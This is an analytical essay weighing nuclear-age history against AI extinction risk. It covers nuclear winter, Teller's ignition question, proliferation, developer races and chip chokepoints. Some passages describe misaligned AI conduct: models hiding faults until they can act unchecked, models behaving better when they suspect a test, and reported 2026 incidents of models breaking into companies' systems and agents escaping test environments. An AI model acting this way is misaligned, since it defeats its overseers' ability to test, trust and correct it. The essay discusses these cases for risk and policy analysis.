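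Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly do not. Ross suspects that the weapons scientists' interests have influenced their judgement. Some forecasters instead suspect bias among researchers on nuclear winter, because many of them have also campaigned for arms control. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

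Neither side's figures come close to extinction. Even in the bottom row of the table, roughly a billion people still have food at the end of the second year, although the cold lasts about a decade and more could starve later. RAND scientist Michael Vermeer studied whether an AI that could fire all of the world's warheads could kill everyone with them, and concludes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans* that it probably could not. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

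Forecasters agree that nuclear weapons are much less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but only a 0.074 per cent chance that they would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians for the 13 nuclear experts were 8 per cent and 0.55 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first in each case suggests that a nuclear catastrophe on that scale would have roughly a 2 to 7 per cent chance of ending in near-extinction.

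### What the survivors do to the argument

The pessimists are right that humanity's survival of the nuclear age is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose that a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, humanity has a 96 per cent chance of surviving for 81 years. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, it still has a 67 per cent chance, so humanity's survival hardly distinguishes between the two. The absence of nuclear war is better evidence for optimists to cite, because it nearly rules out the higher risk.

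This difference also makes the near misses less dire than pessimists often suggest. If the chance of war in October 1962 was one in three, the lower end of Kennedy's odds, then the forecasters' ratio of 2 to 7 per cent puts the chance of extinction between about 0.6 and 2.3 per cent. That is still appalling, but a pessimist can't consistently say that humanity barely escaped extinction in 1962 and that nuclear war, unlike AI, would have left plenty of people to rebuild.

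A nuclear war could cause permanent losses even if humanity survived it. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war could wreck international cooperation and liberal democracy, or lead to the release of biological weapons, leaving the survivors less able to cope with the next danger. If so, there was less room for error than we would conclude from the number of survivors alone.

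Comparisons between the two risks can confuse likelihood with severity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is a wild guess, but that such a catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 1 per cent could agree with him, because that is an eighth of the nuclear experts' figure for a catastrophe, even though it is nearly twice their figure for extinction.

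### Hiroshima and the late discovery of nuclear winter

Room for error also means being able to learn from mistakes while they are still small. The United States had very few atomic bombs in August 1945 and used two of them. People could learn from Hiroshima what such a weapon did to a city, decades before the world's stockpile peaked.

*AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima made a later nuclear war less likely, though its author admits to not having researched the question. The idea is plausible, because the nuclear taboo Tannenwald describes grew out of Hiroshima. Without the bombing, a general might have first tried the bomb in Korea, or even later, when both sides had hydrogen bombs. But Hiroshima did not prevent the arms race, and may even have encouraged it by showing every government how powerful the weapon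 was.

The lesson was also incomplete, because scientists did not work out that smoke from burning cities might cause a worldwide famine until the early 1980s, when the two superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. Governments had exploded well over a thousand nuclear devices in tests by then, but those tests could not reveal the danger because they did not set fire to cities. If nuclear winter is real, scientists discovered it in time more through luck and calculation than through learning from small failures, because a large enough war at any time in the previous twenty years would have caused it before they had identified the risk.

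People can test a technology for decades, see it used in war, and still miss its worst effect because that effect appears only on a large scale, which counts in the pessimists' favour. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI to the uncertain, spreading disruption of a nuclear winter rather than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear war. The comparison is meant to counter all-or-nothing thinking about extinction, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because people took decades to recognise the risk of nuclear winter.

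### A fire in the air and a runaway test

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the possibility with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the bomb project, later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute," and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

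In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller version of the argument. A fire spreads only if each burning region gains more energy than it loses, so the three physicists compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen at each temperature with the energy hot electrons would radiate away. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react practically whenever they touched. The losses still always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of about 1.6 in the worst case, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out a self-spreading explosion in the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

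The physicists thus used theory to settle a question about extinction that nobody could have tested safely. They only had to show that something would always stop the fire, not predict what a bomb would do.

In 1954, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, badly underestimated its yield. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. More than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute almost nothing. When fast neutrons hit the lithium-7, it produced more neutrons and tritium, a fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

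Bravo weakens the claim that engineers understood nuclear weapons well. Its designers overlooked an important reaction, and the same kind of mistake could have ruined the argument about the atmosphere. Underestimating nitrogen's reaction rate by a factor of 2.5 would also have more than used up the smallest margin in the 1946 paper. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Bravo's designers were making their best guess, whereas the three physicists had exaggerated every danger they could think of. Even so, the physicists called for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their paper stayed secret until 1973, so for 27 years hardly anyone outside the weapons programme could check it.

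The two cases suggest a better version of the pessimists' claim, which is that the physicists could set a limit on the worst case even when their predictions were poor, and AI researchers have no way to do this. Nobody knows of a quantity in an AI system comparable to the energy loss, one that a developer could show always exceeds whatever drives the system towards catastrophe.

Vermeer's study is probably the closest AI equivalent of an ignition calculation, and its result was less reassuring. Vermeer's team set out to show that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team could rule out extinction by nuclear weapons, but not by a combination of engineered pathogens or by a few hundred million tonnes of extremely potent greenhouse gases. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to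 help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks this would be immensely hard, but that someone might create an AI that could do it, perhaps by accident.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, answers that an AI in control would have billions of years to deal with isolated survivors. This is a good reply if people have permanently lost control, but in that case the disaster would already have happened, even if some people were still alive. If the AI's attempt to take control failed partway, the survivors might recover as they would from a war.

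### One chance

The argument behind the claim in If Anyone Builds It that humanity gets only one attempt is more careful than the slogan:

1. At some level of ability, a misaligned AI system could kill everyone or take control for good.
2. Below that level, developers can survive their failures, study them and correct them.
3. A system above that level has options that weaker systems lacked, so methods that kept the weaker ones in line may not work on it.
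4. Nobody can test the methods on such a system without exposing humanity to the consequences if they fail.
5. If they do fail, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
6. The methods therefore have to work the first time anyone relies on them at that level.

Pessimists accept that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems. The main disagreement is over the third step, particularly how large the jump is between the last system that could not take over and the first that could.

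Optimists reply that the jump will be small. Companies release a slightly better model every few months, and millions of people soon find its faults. The first dangerous system would closely resemble one that developers had already studied for months. Optimists also expect an intermediate stage, when a misaligned system is capable enough to attempt something terrible but not to succeed. A failed attempt would frighten people as Hiroshima did, but with much less harm.

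Pessimists answer that a system with bad aims might behave well until it could misbehave without being stopped. Such a system would make a failed attempt only if it overestimated its chances, since one that judged them correctly would wait. Developers would then grow more confident with each model that behaved well, even though a waiting system would behave the same way.

A long record of good behaviour is only limited evidence that AI models are free of serious misalignment. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 50 per cent chance that a line of models has no serious misalignment, a 40 per cent chance that it has a kind that each new model has a 30 per cent chance of revealing, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a kind that stays hidden. After five models with no sign of misalignment, the chance of serious misalignment falls from 50 to 25 per cent. After twenty it is about 17 per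 cent, and it can never fall much further, because good behaviour is no evidence against the hidden kind.

Gradual release therefore helps a lot with ordinary faults but not with perfectly hidden ones. An optimist can fairly object that perfect hiding is an extreme assumption. If each model had even a 5 per cent chance of revealing a hidden fault, twenty models that showed no faults would cut the total to about 7 per cent. Developers can also look for evidence beyond behaviour, such as in a model's internal workings. But the nuclear record offers no guidance on hidden faults of this kind, since physicists never had to consider whether a bomb was deliberately concealing a fault during tests.

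### Did the incidents of 2026 work as warnings?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' computer systems during security tests. Optimists had predicted small, visible failures like these, but whether they worked as warnings depends on how people responded.

Several of the year's new rules came too early to count as responses to the disclosures. Illinois adopted its requirement for outside audits of the largest AI developers in July, when the disclosures had barely begun. The European Union's power to inspect models and fine their makers took effect on 2 August, but it comes from a 2024 law.

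Other changes followed the incidents. Companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September. In early December the administration said that six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Trump had called the danger a hoax in September. In November he said that he did not mind guardrails but opposed any form of robust regulation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments.

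The incidents were probably not the only cause, since a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic in September also alarmed many people. The companies kept building, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. So far the warnings have led to promises and inquiries, but no new binding limit on what anyone may build.

The effect on the models is harder to judge. When the UK's AI Security Institute replayed an incident from its own tests, newer Claude models attacked less often than the model in the original incident, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Optimists can see this as a fault that developers found and reduced, while pessimists can reply that a model that behaves better when it suspects a test is the danger described in the one-chance argument.

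A few months is a short time by nuclear standards. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and they took nine years after the 1954 Castle Bravo test to sign a treaty against testing in the atmosphere. They could wait that long because hydrogen bombs were not much more dangerous in 1963 than in 1954. By contrast, no version of the AI systems that broke into those companies' computers existed nine years ago.

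## Did it matter that only a few states had the bomb?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them, Russia and the United States, own about 83 per cent of the usable warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). Pessimists think humanity survived partly because so few states had nuclear weapons, and they expect many more people and organisations to have advanced AI.

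If *n* actors each have a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of *n* actors carries a small risk *p*, the total risk is close to *n* times *p*, so twice as many actors means nearly twice the risk. The years each state has had the bomb add up to a little over 500 state-years since 1945. If each state-year carried a 0.1 per cent risk of a nuclear attack, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about 60 per cent. If the number of nuclear states had instead climbed to 20 by 1975 and stayed there, the total would now be roughly 1,200 state-years, and the chance would be about 30 per cent.

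States affect one another's risk of nuclear war. A nuclear war usually needs two sides, so the number of hostile pairs may matter more than the number of states. Nine states make 36 pairs and twenty make 190, but most pairs, such as Britain and France, have no reason to fight. One state's bomb may also deter others from attacking, or prompt them to build their own. China's first test in 1964 helped prompt India to do so, and India's in 1974 helped prompt Pakistan. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) recounts how Pakistan's programme then became a source of technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya.

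Some nuclear states have also added far more risk than others. Nearly all the known near misses involved the United States or the Soviet Union, and the Cuban missile crisis would probably have gone much the same way if no other state had ever built a bomb. So the small number of nuclear states explains little about how the world got through 1962 or 1983. It helped mainly by limiting where else a similar crisis could start.

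### How the number stayed at nine

John F. Kennedy expected many more states to get the bomb. In a television debate in October 1960, he said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). At a press conference in March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were five at the end of 1964 and seven in 1975, counting India, which called its test peaceful.

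Kennedy's 1963 figures came from a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. According to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built one. The study also estimated how much each country wanted the bomb, which turned out to be a better guide than whether it could build one. Canada could have tested a bomb within a year or two, but its motivation was "very low", and it never did.

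American intelligence agencies were less worried than the president. Three months after the press conference, they concluded that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, 1963). They did not think the cost would stop anyone. They estimated that a programme able to make two bombs a year would cost no more than $180 million, a bit under $1 billion in 2005 dollars (National Security Archive, *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, 2005).

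This supports Mueller, because the agencies made the right forecast five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, which suggests that Kennedy's numbers were too high whatever governments did. But Kennedy said there might be that many nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in banning nuclear tests, and he signed a partial ban later that year. The agencies' forecast also covered only ten years, so it can't explain why, more than sixty years later, there are still only nine nuclear powers.

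The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helps explain why so few states have the bomb. Its five recognised nuclear states promised not to spread the bomb, and its other 186 members promised not to develop one. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea signed and then withdrew (Taipei Times, 2024). The treaty was weak at first. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because France, China and several states with active weapons programmes had declined to join. India's test frightened governments into doing more. Exporting countries drew up a list of equipment they would sell only under international inspection, and formed a group to set common rules.

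Rivals had to cooperate to keep the bomb to a few states. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of the bomb through the dealings of suppliers, buyers and states that block sales. The United States and the Soviet Union blocked sales together, even though they were enemies. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for such cooperation may be eroding.

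Allies also had less need of a bomb if a superpower promised to defend them. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea and found that such guarantees significantly reduced the tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and 10 acquired usable weapons. One of the 10, South Africa, built six bombs and then dismantled them. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and both refused. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

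In 1985 American intelligence concluded that the bomb had not spread as widely as people feared in the 1960s, mainly because the incentives to build one were weaker than they had thought. It also found that the cost of building one had risen and the expected gain had fallen, partly because of the treaty and the export rules. Weak demand and deliberate effort therefore both kept the number of nuclear states small. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because security guarantees and inspections work partly by making governments want the bomb less.

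The number of countries with nuclear weapons may not stay at nine. In May 2026, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that they deadlocked over Iran. According to the Belfer Center, Israel and the United States had attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from the nuclear threshold. Dalton lists six countries friendly to the United States where people are publicly debating getting their own bomb: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Many of these countries no longer trust the United States to defend them, and Ukraine gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons and was later invaded by Russia.

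### Waltz, Sagan and the case for more bombs

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, thought a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer. In a 1981 essay subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that leaders do not attack a country if there is even a small chance that it will destroy one of their cities in return. A few bombs are enough to deter an attack, so new nuclear states would not need to race to build large arsenals. They would also have good reason to guard the few bombs they had.

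Scott Sagan, who had found many accidents in American nuclear forces, replied that Waltz was describing careful governments, but military organisations would handle the bombs. Officers are often more willing than civilians to attack an enemy before it grows strong. Their routines can leave weapons exposed to a surprise attack, and their safety rules fail. Sagan expected new nuclear states to do worse than the superpowers, because many would have weaker civilian control and hostile neighbours. The intelligence agencies had also warned in 1963 that the risk of an unintended or unauthorised explosion would rise with the number of nuclear states.

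Dalton's case against more American allies getting the bomb supports Sagan. A nuclear-armed South Korea or Japan would have very little time to make decisions in a war, so its leaders might let commanders launch nuclear weapons without asking them first, and their enemies might do the same. In 2024 the South Korean president sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a response that would let him declare martial law. Sending them would have been more dangerous if South Korea, like North Korea, had the bomb. A new nuclear state would also be vulnerable to attack while it built its arsenal, perhaps until it had 100 weapons or more.

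India and Pakistan provide the best test. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Waltz would emphasize the restraint, while Sagan would emphasize that one nuclear state bombed bases connected with another's nuclear weapons. There are too few such conflicts to show who is right, but a policy of spreading the bomb would be very hard to reverse if Waltz turned out to be wrong.

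Waltz's argument gives little reason to think that many AI developers would be safer than a few. It depends on fear of retaliation, which does not stop a developer from building a misaligned system by mistake. Sagan's argument applies more easily to AI, since companies also have schedules, habits and secrets. A separate argument for having several developers is that a single company or government with a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, while rivals could keep one another in check. More developers would then reduce the danger of concentrated power but create more chances for one of them to lose control.

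### How many developers are at the frontier?

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI is much harder to contain than nuclear weapons because its development is "diffuse, spanning tens of firms and countries". In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

The contrast between companies and governments still holds, but far fewer companies are at the frontier than "tens of firms" suggests. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders can't measure the gap exactly. Klyman and Piliero recognise that few organisations have the computing power to build advanced models, and that the United States and China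 control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of it.

The number of companies that agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House commitments is a poor estimate of how many are developing advanced AI. Reuters named six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and none of the six is Chinese.

At the frontier, AI in 2026 looks like the nuclear world, with a few leaders and a longer list of smaller powers. The pessimists' reply that few states had the bomb is weaker than it first appears, because few companies have the most advanced AI. But the followers in AI are much closer to the leaders. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and Britain seven years after. In AI the gap is months, though a few months can matter a great deal when the technology improves this fast.

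The short gap means that the number of developers who can reach any given level of ability grows quickly. Suppose that three developers build dangerous systems and that each has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 6 per cent a year. If ten more developers who are no safer can build such systems a year later, the annual risk rises to about 23 per cent. An optimist can fairly reply that the later developers will learn from the first three, who will by then have better systems to defend against the older ones. That would lower the risk from each later developer, but only if they use what the first three learned.

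It is also harder to say who has AI than who has the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its position. They argue that AI is useful by degrees, like engines or electricity, so a country that is slightly behind still gets most of the benefit. They allow that superintelligence might create a sharp divide by giving its first developer a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Pessimists believe superintelligence would create that divide, so they care most about how many developers are close to building it.

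### Presidents and company heads

Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and nobody else has to agree. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the president to the heads of leading AI companies, such as Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic, who also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, that members of Congress have proposed limiting it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

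The comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power, but launching a nuclear weapon and releasing an AI model are very different decisions. A launch kills people within the hour, whereas Gibbons expects the harm from an AI model to come later, through people who use it maliciously. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. On the other hand, voters choose the president, while company heads answer mainly to directors and investors. Presidents have gone eighty-one years without ordering a nuclear attack, but company heads release new models several times a year as a normal part of business.

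Governments can still overrule AI companies. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Lawfare explained in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal of the models, both of which belonged to Anthropic. No government has ever been able to disable another country's bombs this way. Since the three leading AI companies are all American, the US government probably has more power over the most advanced AI than anyone had over the world's nuclear arsenals after 1949.

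Using that power gives other countries a reason to build their own models. Allies did without the bomb partly because they could rely on American protection, and doubts about that protection have revived talk of a bomb in Seoul and Warsaw. Companies and governments abroad can likewise do without their own frontier model as long as they can rent one from an American company, but the June shutdown showed them that Washington can cut off their access overnight.

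State control would not necessarily be safer either. Governments owned every nuclear weapon and hid their mistakes for decades. The 1969 review of the Goldsboro accident stayed secret for more than forty years, while Anthropic, Meta and Google have already disclosed their models' break-ins. Companies keep plenty of secrets too, but their customers, competitors and outside testers may expose them.

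### What a developer earns from taking risks

A state that launched a nuclear attack would have gained almost nothing and might have been destroyed. A developer that builds a stronger AI model earns money and prestige, and can earn more by building the next one. This difference would remain even if there were only nine AI developers, the same as the number of nuclear states.

The difference in incentives between nuclear weapons and AI is easy to overstate, because it compares using a bomb with building a model. Governments wanted to build bombs too. The intelligence estimates listed prestige among the reasons countries sought them, and the superpowers built tens of thousands. But a state could build a bomb, enjoy the prestige and never use it. Deterrence, the nuclear taboo and leaders' fear all helped keep states from using the bombs they had built. In the pessimists' scenario, AI has no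 such gap between building and using, because building and running a sufficiently capable system is both the dangerous act and what earns the money.

Optimists can answer that the profit motive also rewards developers for making AI reliable, because customers pay for systems that do what they ask. This incentive applies to faults that customers notice, but it is much weaker for hidden faults, which would not reduce sales.

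The owners of AI companies could lose their own lives too, but competition weakens that reason to be careful. Suppose a developer can gain 10 units by building a more capable model, but doing so carries a 4 per cent risk of a disaster in which it would lose 500. A developer with no close rival expects to lose 20 units for a gain of 10, so it waits. Now suppose an equal rival will build such a model anyway. The developer would also lose 15 units of business by waiting, so going ahead is worth 25. Since the rival is already running a 4 per cent risk, going ahead raises the total risk only to 7.8 per cent, which adds an expected loss of about 19 units. The developer therefore goes ahead. If the rival reasons the same way, each takes a risk it would have refused alone.

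The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a race between two or three equals can be more dangerous than the simple formula suggests. Each developer's risk is fixed in the formula, but in this example the risk that developers accept depends on how close their rivals are. A leader several years ahead would have time to wait. Hatz reports that closely matched competitors were also particularly dangerous in a formal model of technology races. Spending more on safety could increase the total risk in that model, because it encouraged developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

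The same concentration makes an agreement easier. If each party to a deal has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 per cent with three parties and 12 per cent with twenty. The United States could impose rules on the three leading companies through its own law, and a deal with China would cover most of the world's computing power. The equal rivals in the example would both be better off if both waited, so each should want a binding rule, provided it could check that the other was obeying. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of the bomb when both wanted the number of nuclear states to stay small. The United States and China might find a similar shared interest in AI, but both have more to lose by holding back because of the commercial rewards.

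An agreement among AI developers would not remove the risk from users. Only the nine states that own nuclear weapons can use them. A few companies build the leading AI models, but more than a billion people use AI. If each of a billion users had an independent one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 63 per cent. These chances are not independent, however, because users of the same model face the same safeguards. A company can block almost all dangerous requests at once by training its model to refuse them, but if someone publishes a way around the safeguards, anyone can use it until the company fixes the flaw.

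## Does AI have anything like the scarcity of fissile material?

Most groups that might want a nuclear weapon can't build one, because they can't get highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These fissile materials are a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets governments monitor or stop production. Pessimists often say that AI has no such barrier. The best candidate for one is compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models.

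### Material and knowledge

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them is slow. A modern enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the plant needs hundreds or thousands of them to reach the roughly 90 per cent uranium-235 that weapons designers prefer. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and workers at a reprocessing plant must then dissolve the used fuel behind thick shielding and extract the plutonium chemically.

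The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that this is the approximate amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. People often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

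Some plants that make fissile material are easy to detect. A reactor gives off heat that satellites can see, and reprocessing releases a radioactive gas, krypton-85. Centrifuges are easier to hide, because they use little power and fit inside an ordinary building or a mountain. Inspectors in Iraq missed a large enrichment programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Iran began building enrichment plants in secret at Natanz and Fordow, but outsiders exposed both before they were running. Control of fissile material has never been perfect, but building a plant takes years, which gives other governments time to find it.

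Knowledge is a weaker barrier. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, to design a bomb from published sources alone. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Documents that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 describe how it worked. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that its reactions could not give them hints. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could have finished much sooner with a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type, but they chose a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They completed their design in December 1966, after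 about three person-years of work. A senior colleague later told them that it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) doubts that anyone should cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. Censors removed most of the laboratory's assessment from the published report. In the part that remains, the laboratory wrote that its own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that their confidence in the yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Newer documents somewhat support the physicists. A State Department notice called the design workable, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's reports on the experiment, told officials that it had been a success. But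 the yield is still secret, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

Even if the design was poor, a country could have improved it by hiring better physicists, but it needed an industry to get the plutonium. The experiment's final report estimated that making 50 kilograms would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million (roughly $600 million today) and need several hundred staff. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, well short of what its designers had intended, but its later bombs worked. A country needs fissile material to test any design, even a good one, and to learn from designs that fail.

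### If the bomb had been easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had not required scarce fissile material. In his story, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

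In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed students wonder what the danger was, and some of them work it out. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries might win public support after a few cities had been destroyed, but people would hide some. In the optimistic version, a police state keeps some order through constant surveillance and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

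This luck differs from the luck in the near misses. An officer has to be there to doubt every false alarm, but a bomb needs kilograms of fissile material today just as it did in 1945, so relying on that requirement is not a repeated gamble. It was still luck, because nobody chose it. People deserve credit for the treaties and inspections that made use of it, and Bostrom gives them some, but inspectors could do their job only because there was something scarce to inspect. The nuclear record is therefore partly a result of physics, and that part is not evidence of humanity's skill with dangerous technologies.

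Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and none was black. That is some evidence that black balls are rare, although most past inventions could not have destroyed civilisation however badly people used them. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one. AI would resemble the easily made nuclear bomb in his thought experiment only if almost anyone could build or run a system capable of destroying civilisation, and nobody could defend against it. The thought experiment gives no evidence on either point, so the comparison has to start with what building and running AI requires.

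### Chips and data centres

The supply of AI chips is, if anything, more concentrated than the supply of enriched uranium. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts of the chips that do the calculating. Scher says this estimate is speculative, but even if there were ten factories, inspectors could monitor all of them.

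However, a rival with enough money and time can change this concentration, and China is trying to do so. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its own chips would support it, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, cautions that training has several stages, the first by far the most expensive, and that Huawei did not specify which ones ran on its chips.

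Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

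But 11 per cent of a fast-growing total can be a lot. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If Nvidia's output grows at the same rate, 11 per cent of its 2028 output will equal about two thirds of its 2026 output. The United States can also open the chokepoint by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

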